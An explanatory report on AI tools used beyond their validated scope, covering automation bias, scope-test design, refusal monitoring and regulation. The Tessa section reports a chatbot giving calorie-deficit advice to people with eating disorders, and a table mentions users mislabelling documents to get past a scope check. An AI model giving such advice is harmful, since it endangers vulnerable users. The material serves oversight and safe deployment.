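Users may keep trusting a tool outside its validated scope for a long time, even as they gain experience with it. Suppose a firm sends the tool 1,000 requests, of which 20 are out of scope, and the tool is wrong on 1 percent of in-scope requests and 40 percent of the others. It will make about 18 errors, an overall rate of 1.8 percent, which looks good. Eight of those errors come from the 20 out-of-scope requests, but the firm would discover this only if it recorded errors by type of document.

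The experimental evidence that people check a tool less as it proves reliable is limited. All the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell whether those suggestions made them more trusting. A review, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?*, describes a study that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order made no difference to whether they accepted later ones.

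There is clearer evidence that many people don't check AI output at all. Lack and colleagues cite research on Google's AI-written search summaries, in which fewer than 1 percent of searchers clicked through to check the summary against its source. Many searches are trivial, though, so this is weak evidence of how a lawyer or doctor behaves.

People who stop checking may also become worse at it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced software that points out growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. When the endoscopists worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients might explain the fall.

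Liu, Han and colleagues report that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this is why AI has helped more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly look at a marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much of the work of making one. Similarly, a passage highlighted by a contract-review tool is easier to check than the tool's opinion on enforceability.

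### Fluent language, human-like design and official approval

A chat assistant that discusses one clause articulately may seem able to discuss any clause, whereas a sepsis score of 73 gives no impression that the model knows about anything else. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They suggest that this may happen even when people know they are dealing with a computer.

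Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied 1,256 people who used a financial advice system with various human-like designs. Those who found it more human-like tended to trust it more and, through this trust, to see its advice as less risky. People who knew little about finance tended to see less risk when they found the system more human-like, but those who knew a lot tended to see more.

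This suggests that a friendly persona is most dangerous for the customers least able to judge the advice. But the researchers could randomise only the design, not how human each person found the AI, and people who trust AI may find it more human. Perceived risk is also not the same as a decision to invest or borrow.

Dreyfuss and Raux provide stronger causal evidence, because they varied how human-like the AI appeared and found that people over-used it less when it looked less human. They tested only maths questions, so the size of the effect may differ for contracts or medicine. Even so, removing a human name, a face and small talk from a specialised tool is easy and seems worth doing.

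There is much less evidence about brands and official approval. Buyers may well take a famous name or a regulator's clearance as a sign that a tool is good at everything it offers. Delegates at the MHRA workshop worried that customers would mistake self-certification for a mark of quality, but they had no experimental evidence of how often this happens. The experiment that labelled identical advice as coming from an AI or a human expert suggests that the label on advice can matter less than one would expect, although it did not compare brands.

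### How workplaces extend a tool

An organisation can get into the habit of over-trusting a tool without anyone deciding that it should. FINOS's *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, warns that staff may use a tool well beyond its validated scope because it seems capable. In one example, a firm introduces a language model to help write to clients, and staff later use it to generate investment advice. In another, staff draft loan agreements with a tool meant for summarising internal reports. These examples are hypothetical, and the entry has no figures on how common such use is.

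In a legal department, for example, a lawyer with an urgent deadline might upload a lease to the contract reviewer and find that the result looks fine. She tells a colleague, who does the same. After a few months the team reviews all its leases this way, and new staff assume that someone approved it. Each person has taken the previous person's experience as evidence, although nobody compared the results with a careful reading.

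Time pressure probably makes this worse, because it gives people a reason to try the tool on new work and leaves them less time to check the result. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Banning new uses may only lead staff to hide them, but they have a reason to ask first if a manager can arrange a quick comparison on, say, 20 leases.

### Disclaimers, labels and confidence displays

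A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is the easiest remedy to add and probably the weakest, since it applies equally to every answer. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every question and still adjusted their estimates too slowly. This evidence is indirect, but a disclaimer is likely to have less effect than that feedback did.

A label that gives the tool's record on the task at hand, such as "Right on 3 of 10 grammar questions", might do better because users would not have to work out the accuracy themselves. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing such information for each kind of task but did not test it.

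Scope labels, such as the earlier "not tested on leases", go further. They can be shown only when needed, and they correct the assumption that success with supply agreements is evidence about leases. But the case for them rests more on reasoning than on trials. The US government abolished compulsory source attributes partly because it had no evidence that clinicians read them. This suggests that few users will see a label in a separate document, so it should appear next to the answer.

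Confidence displays are meant to direct users' attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. They can show the model's general accuracy, its confidence in the particular case, or both. Lahore University of Management Sciences' registered trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives physicians both the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

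Such a display can be useful only if the confidence is well founded. In the earlier example of German employment contracts, the tool gave answers a 98 percent chance of being right when only 60 percent of them were. A green light would encourage users to accept answers they should doubt. For a request that fails the scope check, the display should therefore show "not tested" instead of a colour or a percentage.

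### Explanations

Explanations have had mixed results in helping users spot bad advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or with step-by-step reasoning.

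| Format | Model's diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25 to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

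Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. But physicians shown this format also got better advice, because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The researchers still found a benefit after adjusting for this difference. They found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but they point out that this excludes the cases where AI support made the biggest difference.

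The figures for the list are worrying because doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. A list may make them think the model has already considered the alternatives. But each format produced errors on a somewhat different set of cases, and radiologists might have made some of those wrong diagnoses anyway, as the doctors in Spain often did.

Lack and colleagues oppose showing step-by-step reasoning to users at all. They argue that the reasoning shown may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that it makes the model seem to understand more than it does. They cite research showing that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. In one study, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts said "the model must know something I don't". In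 another study, on skin conditions, explanations from language models increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resistant.

A complete ban seems too strong given the results from radiologists, who were judging cases in their own field. But the objection is persuasive for out-of-scope requests. A language model can explain a German non-compete clause as fluently as an English one, and a lawyer who knows only English law cannot spot a flaw in the explanation. Pointing to the source is safer, because the lawyer can at least confirm that the clause contains the words the tool attributes to it.

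### Judging first

Another remedy is to have users record their own judgement before they see the tool's. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. One drawback, which Lack and colleagues cite from the same experiment, is that people tend to prefer designs that demand less of them. Liu, Han and colleagues describe a way to train doctors in which trainees state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation, but the paper doesn't report testing whether this reduces errors.

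The main problem with making lawyers read the whole contract before they see the review tool's results is that it saves the firm little time. The firm could instead require this for a random 5 percent of contracts. At 1,000 contracts a year and 15 minutes per reading, that would take about 12.5 hours a year. It would keep lawyers in practice, and their disagreements with the tool would show where it needs attention.

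Judging first also requires the user to have relevant expertise. It would help an experienced radiologist with a mammogram, but not a sales manager with a lease. For users who lack the expertise, a referral is better than a request for their opinion.

### Training

Training in AI is a popular remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. In the trial of erroneous advice, physicians were misled even though they had taken a 20-hour AI course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a lecture and a practical exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at this stage of medical training remains limited.

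Knowing more about AI may not make people more cautious. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants with higher AI literacy expected the assistant to be more accurate before seeing any of its answers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make for a user in economic problems, such as how much risk to take. Their predictions leaned towards their own choices, and those with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately. This experiment concerned preferences rather than ability, but it is further evidence that ordinary use doesn't teach people how a model behaves.

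Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people better. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than beginners did, and physicians resisted them more than lay people did. But people often use a tool outside its validated scope because the request is outside their own expertise too.

Training might work better if it showed the particular tool failing. A firm could spend half an hour showing lawyers five leases in which the contract reviewer missed something important, next to five supply agreements that it handled well. Vafa and colleagues offer some support for this approach. Their model of people's judgements predicted that seeing a wrong answer would change someone's expectations 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a right answer. Such a session would need testing, but it addresses misplaced trust in the tool more directly than a general course on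 AI does.

### When users ignore good advice

Users can also trust a tool too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult written cases. Their median score was 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the physicians who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or written poor prompts.

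Cusacovich and colleagues note that, according to more recent research, physicians may benefit more if they receive structured training or follow a set procedure for using the model. Training may therefore help people use good advice more than it protects them from bad advice.

Ignoring a good tool can do serious harm. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method. A warning that made radiologists ignore such a tool could lead to deaths. Distrust can also carry over between tasks. If a contract-review tool answers questions about leases badly, users may lose trust in its work on supply agreements.

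A remedy for over-trust therefore has to reduce reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on right advice. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 900 right and 100 wrong, and that when users reject the advice, their own answer is right half the time. The figures below are invented to show how two remedies might compare.

| Remedy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong decisions |
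|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 60% | 98 |
| General warning on every answer | 80% | 40% | 160 |
| Flag on the doubtful answers only | 96% | 40% | 88 |

Users follow wrong advice equally often with the warning and with the flag, but the warning leads to 62 more wrong decisions than doing nothing because users also reject a fifth of the right advice. A study that measured only how often users followed wrong advice would not detect this harm. Before adopting any remedy, the deployer should ask how often users followed wrong advice, how often they rejected right advice, and whether the test included out-of-scope requests.

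## Testing the limits before release and watching them in use

Before release, the developer has to count on a test set how many out-of-scope requests the tool accepts and how many in-scope requests it refuses, because nobody can predict these numbers from its design. The deployer then has to keep watching for these errors, because users, inputs and software all change.

### Building the test set

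The test set needs in-scope requests, obvious out-of-scope requests and near misses, which fall just outside the scope. In-scope requests show when the tool wrongly refuses. Obvious out-of-scope requests are easy to write, but a few dozen are enough because good models decline nearly all of them. Most of the work should go into near misses, because users send them in good faith and scope checks catch fewer of them.

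For a scoring model, the developer can use the eligibility rules to generate many test cases just inside and just outside the limits. An adult sepsis model should be tested on one patient who turned 18 today and another who turns 18 tomorrow. A credit model should be tested on one file whose oldest account has been open for exactly six months and another whose oldest account is a day short of that. An error on these cases usually comes from a bug that the developer can fix at once.

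A language-model tool needs more imagination. This is a possible test set for the contract reviewer trained on CUAD, based on its earlier scope statement:

| Kind of request | Number | Examples | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 300 | Finding the exclusivity clause in a distribution agreement, including long and badly drafted ones | Highlight the passage or report "no clause found" |
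| Obviously out of scope | 50 | A recipe, a poem, help with a tax return | Decline |
| Near miss: contract type | 75 | A lease, an employment contract, a non-disclosure agreement with the title "Supply Terms" | Decline and refer |
| Near miss: governing law | 75 | A supply agreement under English law, or one that names no law | Decline, or ask which law applies |
| Near miss: task | 75 | "Would this hold up in court?" | Decline and refer |
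| Near miss: clause | 75 | Finding an indemnity or a confidentiality clause | State that the tool did not look for it |
| Mixed | 100 | Finding the liability cap and the indemnity | Answer the covered part and name the part left out |

Developers tend to write test requests in the vocabulary of the scope statement, but users are more likely to type "is this non-compete any good?" than "assess enforceability". Requests from a pilot or a helpdesk log are better. If there are none, the developer can ask lawyers who haven't read the statement what they would want from the tool. The test requests must also be separate from the examples used to build the scope check, or the results will greatly overstate how well the tool handles new kinds of near miss.

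Several experts should then label each request independently. Suppose three lawyers all agree on the 350 requests that are in scope or obviously out of scope, but on only 240 of the 300 near misses. Their agreement is 91 percent overall but 80 percent on the near misses. The developer should look at the near-miss figure, since nobody disputes that a request for a recipe is out of scope.

A majority vote would settle the other 60 labels but would not fix the wording that caused the disagreement. For example, two lawyers might accept a supply agreement that also leases equipment to the buyer, while the third rejects it because the statement excludes leases. The developer has to decide whether "leases" means only leases of land and buildings, then rewrite the statement and ask the lawyers to relabel the affected requests. If they still disagree, the tool should treat such contracts as out of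 scope until the wording is clear.

### Reporting missed requests and wrong refusals separately

A single score can hide a trade-off that matters a great deal to the buyer. Suppose version A of the contract reviewer misses 2 percent of out-of-scope requests and wrongly refuses 12 percent of in-scope ones, while version B misses 12 percent and wrongly refuses 2 percent. Both versions score 93 percent if the score is the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of request.

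The next table shows the total cost of missed requests and referrals per 1,000 requests. It uses the earlier costs of £5,000 per error and £200 per referral, and an assumed error rate of 40 percent for answers to missed requests.

| Out-of-scope share | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | £32,480 | £20,480 |
| 30% | £87,600 | £127,600 |

A firm that sends the tool mostly suitable contracts should choose version B, and a firm that sends it all sorts of documents should choose version A. Neither firm could work this out from the combined score.

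Developers also need to break down both error rates by type of request, language, and patient or customer group. The Indian eye-screening system, for example, refused pictures from people over 60 about twice as often as pictures from younger people. Language matters even for a contract reviewer that accepts only English contracts, because a user may ask in Spanish about an English contract. If the scope statement doesn't cover that case, the developer needs to fix that gap too.

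Testing one message at a time can make a chat tool look safer than it is. If the tool has a 1 percent chance of answering each out-of-scope message, and the chances are independent, a user who sends 20 of them has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The chance may also rise during a conversation, as it did for some models in OffTopicEval. To check for this, the developer can send the same request, just outside the tool's scope, as the first, tenth and twentieth message and compare the results. The test report should give both the share of out-of-scope messages the tool answered and the share of conversations in which it answered at least one.

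### How many test requests are enough

Suppose the contract reviewer correctly declines all 300 near misses. By the formula used earlier for the 102 test contracts, the true miss rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

or about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of trials. One miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and two would raise it to 2.1 percent.

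A firm that sends the tool 1,000 requests a week, 40 of them out of scope, could therefore still have about 21 missed requests a year after a test with no misses. That may be acceptable for contract summaries, which a lawyer will read anyway, but it would be much harder to accept for a sepsis model that scores children by mistake. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

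The limit is also higher for each type of request taken alone. With 75 near misses about governing law and no errors, the true miss rate for that type could be as high as 3.9 percent. A developer particularly worried about foreign contracts should test more of those instead of adding tests evenly across all types.

These figures assume that the requests are independent and resemble the ones users will send. If the developer wrote 30 near misses and had a model reword each one ten times, the evidence may be closer to 30 trials than 300, and for 30 trials the limit is 9.5 percent. The developer should also count each request only once, however many times it is run. Repeated runs are still useful, because a language model may decline a request once and answer it the next time.

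### Signals to watch in use

After release, the deployer no longer has a correct label for every request and has to rely on several indirect signals. There is no standard method for this yet. Malek explains in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that on 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use.

The most detailed recent proposal is *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft with no legal force from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national device regulators coordinate. It recommends logging each input and output with the time and model version, choosing alert thresholds in advance, and tracking performance by patient group and site. For generative AI, it also suggests keeping users' prompts and the model's replies, with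 privacy safeguards, to find people using a device beyond its intended use. Software could sort the prompts by risk and send the worrying ones to a person.

The refusal rate is the easiest signal to collect, but it does not count out-of-scope requests that the tool failed to refuse. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the answered requests. If 1 percent of answered requests are out of scope, a random sample of 200 will contain two on average, but has a 13 percent chance of containing none. The deployer can improve the odds of finding them by adding extra requests that barely passed the scope check or came from new users.

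Input drift is a change in the mix of cases the tool receives. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands, compare each band's current share a with its share e when they validated the model, and add up

(a − e) × ln(a / e)

over all the bands. Suppose 10 percent of applicants in the validation data had credit histories shorter than two years, 40 percent had two to ten years, and 50 percent had more. The shares are now 25, 40 and 35 percent. The index is 0.14 + 0 + 0.05, or 0.19. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look and one above 0.25 is a major shift. The index doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate, so the lender still has to check how well it works for people with short histories.

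Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is working well, because a user who receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain. IMDRF suggests also looking at how often hospital clinicians override a device, since frequent overrides can point to a problem even when the model seems to perform normally.

Outcomes are the best evidence where the deployer can get them. A hospital learns within days whether most patients had sepsis, though an alert can change the treatment and therefore the recorded outcome. A lender waits months or years for repayments and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A law firm may learn of a missed clause only if the parties get into a dispute.

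### An alarm limit for refusals

Refusals vary from week to week by chance, so the deployer needs a rule for deciding when a change deserves attention. If a tool receives n requests and normally refuses a share p of them, a common upper limit is three standard errors above the expected number:

np + 3√(np(1 − p))

With 1,000 requests a week and a normal refusal rate of 4 percent, the expected number of refusals is 40 and the standard error is √38.4, or 6.2. The upper limit, three standard errors above the expected number, is 58.6, so 59 or more refusals should set off the alarm. That would happen by chance in only about one week in 400. At the lower limit, 21 or fewer refusals should also set off the alarm.

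The weekly limit catches sudden changes but often misses small ones. If the refusal rate rose to 5 percent and stayed there, the alarm would sound in only about one week in nine. A second limit of 198 refusals in 4,000 requests, counted over four weeks, would help, because a lasting rise to 5 percent would exceed it more than half the time. Small changes are even harder to detect at a clinic with 50 requests a week, where the weekly limit is 7 refusals, or 14 percent. Such a clinic would do better to pool its figures with those of other clinics.

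The calculation also assumes that requests arrive independently. One lawyer who uploads 30 leases in an afternoon can set off the alarm alone, so the first step is to see who sent the refused requests. After that, the deployer can work through the likely causes:

| Change in refusals | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | A new team is sending out-of-scope work | Compare refusals by team and document type |
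| Rise | In-scope inputs look different, such as scans instead of clean files | Count wrong refusals in a sample |
| Rise | A data feed has failed and required values are missing | Compare the recorded reasons for refusal |
| Rise or fall | An update has changed the scope check | Run the test set again |
| Fall | Users have learned what the tool covers | See whether fewer out-of-scope requests arrive |
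| Fall | Users now take other work to a general chatbot | Ask people whom the tool refused |
| Fall | Users have found a way around the check, such as labelling a lease as a supply agreement | Read a sample of answered requests |

The refusal rate can stay steady while the scope check gets worse, because a rise in wrong refusals can cancel out a rise in out-of-scope requests that the tool answers. The deployer can catch some of these cases by having software send a few known out-of-scope requests every day. If the tool answers one, the scope check has failed.

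### The Tessa chatbot

Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that a US charity withdrew in 2023, shows the risk of changing a tool after validation. A team including researchers from Stanford and Washington University in St. Louis designed it to deliver a prevention programme called Body Positive. It ran on a platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. The programme had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and healthy eating. Software classified users' messages as positive or negative, but people had written the replies in advance.

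*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that the programme was limited to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The screening survey excluded women who appeared to have one already and directed them to other help.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial that compared the scripted programme with a waiting list in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, but the differences were small, at 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six. Overall symptoms of eating disorders also improved more at three months, but not at six, and there was no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal. The odds of remaining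 free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group at both points. A waiting-list comparison can't separate the effect of this programme from the effect of getting any attention, but this was better evidence than many health chatbots have.

Even the scripted version made mistakes. When the chatbot asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the chatbot congratulated her on her hard work. The team read transcripts every month to find such replies and rewrote them. Seven reviewers covered more than 150,000 messages in at most 60 hours over six months, or less than 1.5 seconds per message. That is enough time to spot an obviously odd reply but leaves little time to judge advice. Chan and colleagues warned that reviews should continue even after a program is final, because changes can introduce new faults, as happened when a new reminder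 stopped users from opting out of messages.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had helped fund the work, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass made what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so the chatbot could produce replies that nobody had written or reviewed. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told the charity about it and NEDA would not have approved it.

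There were warnings before the withdrawal. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder group sent screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass removed the wording. Rauws said it came from the script, not generative AI, but the psychologist who helped lead the original team denied that her team wrote it. Rauws also described an incident in early 2023 in which the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

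The likely users were also changing. On 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that the helpline would close. A recording in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* mentions a "transition to Tessa" around 1 June. Many people who contacted the helpline were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency, so their needs were very different from those of the women in the trial. NEDA later said that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline. KFF Health News reports that a volunteer who tried some of the helpline's common questions on the chatbot received irrelevant links.

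In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The chatbot suggested that she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that it also recommended skin calipers for measuring body fat. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with anorexia, though it may suit some people who need to lose weight for their health. A psychologist who tested the chatbot received similar recommendations. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organisation her screenshots.

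NEDA and Cass gave figures suggesting the problem was rare. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that Cass found about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1 percent. Thompson told HuffPost, the AI Incident Database's source, that even this rate was unacceptable. The percentage is also misleading because the total seems to include users' own messages and routine replies. If only 500 of those messages had asked about food or weight, 25 harmful replies would be a rate of 5 percent. At that rate, 60 test questions about weight would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem before release.

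Thompson also said that 5,289 people had used Tessa without NEDA seeing anything like this, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*. But any conversations from before the upgrade don't show how the new version behaves, and a user at risk of an eating disorder might welcome diet tips rather than complain about them. Thompson blamed "bad actors" for trying to trick the chatbot during a surge in traffic. Some users may have tried, but Maxwell opened with a question that any visitor to the site might ask.

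### When an update voids the validation

The trial tested a fixed set of replies on women who did not appear to have an eating disorder. By 2023, Tessa could also generate new replies, so the trial no longer showed how the tool as a whole would behave, even though its name, website and purpose were the same.

A filter might have blocked some of the harmful replies. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) proposes one that checks for forbidden words and patterns, then has a language model write a reply, if one is allowed, and judge whether it follows the rules. Using one model for both tasks saves time and money, but if the model doesn't identify diet advice as harmful, it may include that advice in a reply and then approve it. The prototype blocked forbidden content in a set of representative conversations, but that isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail with real users. NEDA would also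 have needed another way to find out that its chatbot had changed.

Smaller updates can also void a validation. Many specialised tools use another company's general model, and IMDRF lists changes to such models among the risks for medical devices. A new model version may find more clauses but also answer more questions about enforceability. It can also shift the scores that the scope check uses, so the tool refuses far more or far fewer requests at the old cut-off.

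The developer should keep the tool on one model version where the supplier allows it, and run the full test set before moving to a new one. Someone has to read the new version's errors as well as compare the totals. If both versions got 6 of the 300 near misses wrong, the update may still have fixed four errors and introduced four others. A new feature, such as a chat box, needs its own scope statement and near misses, because the old test set doesn't cover it. The deployer's contract should require notice of every change to the model, the prompt or the features, and allow a return to the previous version.

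Regulators are still working out how to handle generative AI in medical devices. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the subject. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring after release may have to cover the underlying general model as well as the manufacturer's own version of it.

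The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and some problems only appear in real use. But it works only if someone notices errors quickly and can still undo the harm. At NEDA, an outsider's screenshots exposed the problem months after the upgrade. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is little practical experience to settle the question.

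### Extending the scope

The requests a tool declines are a good guide to what it should cover next. The University of Notre Dame's *Test, Launch, and Maintain*, a guide to running chatbots, advises staff to read the logs for what people asked for and didn't get. Suppose the contract reviewer declined 240 leases in six months, most of them for offices in New York. The developer could propose to cover ten kinds of clause in office leases under New York law. It would need clients' permission to keep their documents for testing.

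The developer should write down the new scope and the pass mark before running any tests, because it is tempting to adjust both after seeing the results. Suppose the pass mark is 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of leases have a serious error. The tool passes with no serious errors in 59 leases, or with at most two in 124. Even a tool with a true error rate of 2 percent has only a 55 percent chance of passing the test with 124 leases, so the developer may want a larger sample.

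The next step is a silent run, in which the tool processes each new lease in the background while the user still receives the message that nobody has tested it on leases. Lawyers review the leases as usual, and the developer compares their findings with the tool's. IMDRF describes this kind of silent testing for medical devices, where clinicians work as usual without seeing the model's output. Because users don't see the results, a silent run can't show whether they will trust the tool too much. The leases may also be unrepresentative, since people who know that a tool declines leases mostly stop uploading them.

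Each new site needs its own check. The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert levels. Similarly, a firm that handles shop leases in Texas can't rely on test results for New York office leases. Releasing the tool in phases, starting with one team, limits the harm if the tests missed something and lets the developer watch how people use the tool's results.

Someone who doesn't gain from the extension should approve it and record the evidence. The developer then has to revise the scope statement, eligibility rules, refusal messages and test set together, and reset the alarm limit for refusals. If leases accounted for 13 of the 40 refusals in a normal week, a normal week now has 27, and the upper limit falls from 59 to 43. Under the old limit, refusals could double without triggering the alarm.

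The developer or deployer should also be ready to narrow the scope or retire the tool. The Notre Dame guide recommends retiring a chatbot when nobody owns its content, when reviews have stopped, or when it has a quality problem that staff can't solve.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer of a regulated medical device may need a regulator's permission for a significant change, which can slow fixes and improvements to a model. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer ask for permission in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews this plan along with the device. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

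The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance for devices that use AI. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need a new application.

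IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a final document, describes a similar approach for medical software generally. A plan has three parts. The description of changes lists each planned change and the reason for it. The change plan sets out the data, the tests, the pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The pass marks should be numerical, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and the plan needs a way to stop the release of any change that fails them.

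Suppose a sepsis model is intended for adults in hospital, but the manufacturer has validated it only in emergency departments and on general wards. A plan might allow the manufacturer to add intensive care after a silent run at three hospitals, provided the AUC is at least 0.80 and the model raises no more than a fixed number of false alarms. If the AUC is 0.76, intensive care stays out of scope. Adding children would change the intended use, so the manufacturer would have to apply again.

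A change control plan can therefore widen the validated scope but generally can't widen the intended use. IMDRF gives the example of using newer data to extend a model to more of its existing patient population. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes narrow exceptions in the FDA's approach for a device's stated indications. For some moderate-risk devices, a plan may add a compatible component or a new genetic variant. For the highest-risk class, it may name a specific group of patients within a population the FDA has already authorised.

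Not every country accepts these plans, and a manufacturer that revises its plan will usually need a new authorisation. Hospitals should ask for the current plan and how they will be told about each update. They should also run their own test cases after each update, because a change that passed at the manufacturer's test sites may fail at theirs.

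## Who is responsible when a tool is used outside its scope

After a harmful out-of-scope answer, the developer can point to the instructions, the deployer to the professional who acted on the answer, and the professional to the lack of an on-screen warning. Each has legal or professional duties, which vary by field and country. Most of these duties depend on the tool's intended use rather than its validated scope, so a use can be lawful without any evidence that the tool works for it.

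### Off-label use in medicine

US law gives clinicians much more freedom than developers. According to the United States Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), federal device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. The same section keeps the ban on promoting unapproved uses. A radiologist may therefore use an imaging tool intended for adults on a child, but the company's sales staff may not suggest it. The section does not protect the radiologist from a negligence claim.

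A device's intended use depends on the company's intent, as shown by its labels, advertisements, staff and product design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), merely knowing that clinicians use a device in another way does not create a new intended use. So a company does not need authorisation for children just because its logs include hundreds of children's scans. This rule is fair to companies that can't control how doctors use their devices, but it gives them little reason to act on what they know.

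Companies may also get more room to discuss such uses. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) covers scientific information that companies send to clinicians about unapproved uses. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, the agency does not intend to treat such a message, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use. The FDA marked the guidance as not yet in effect, pending a decision by the White House budget office.

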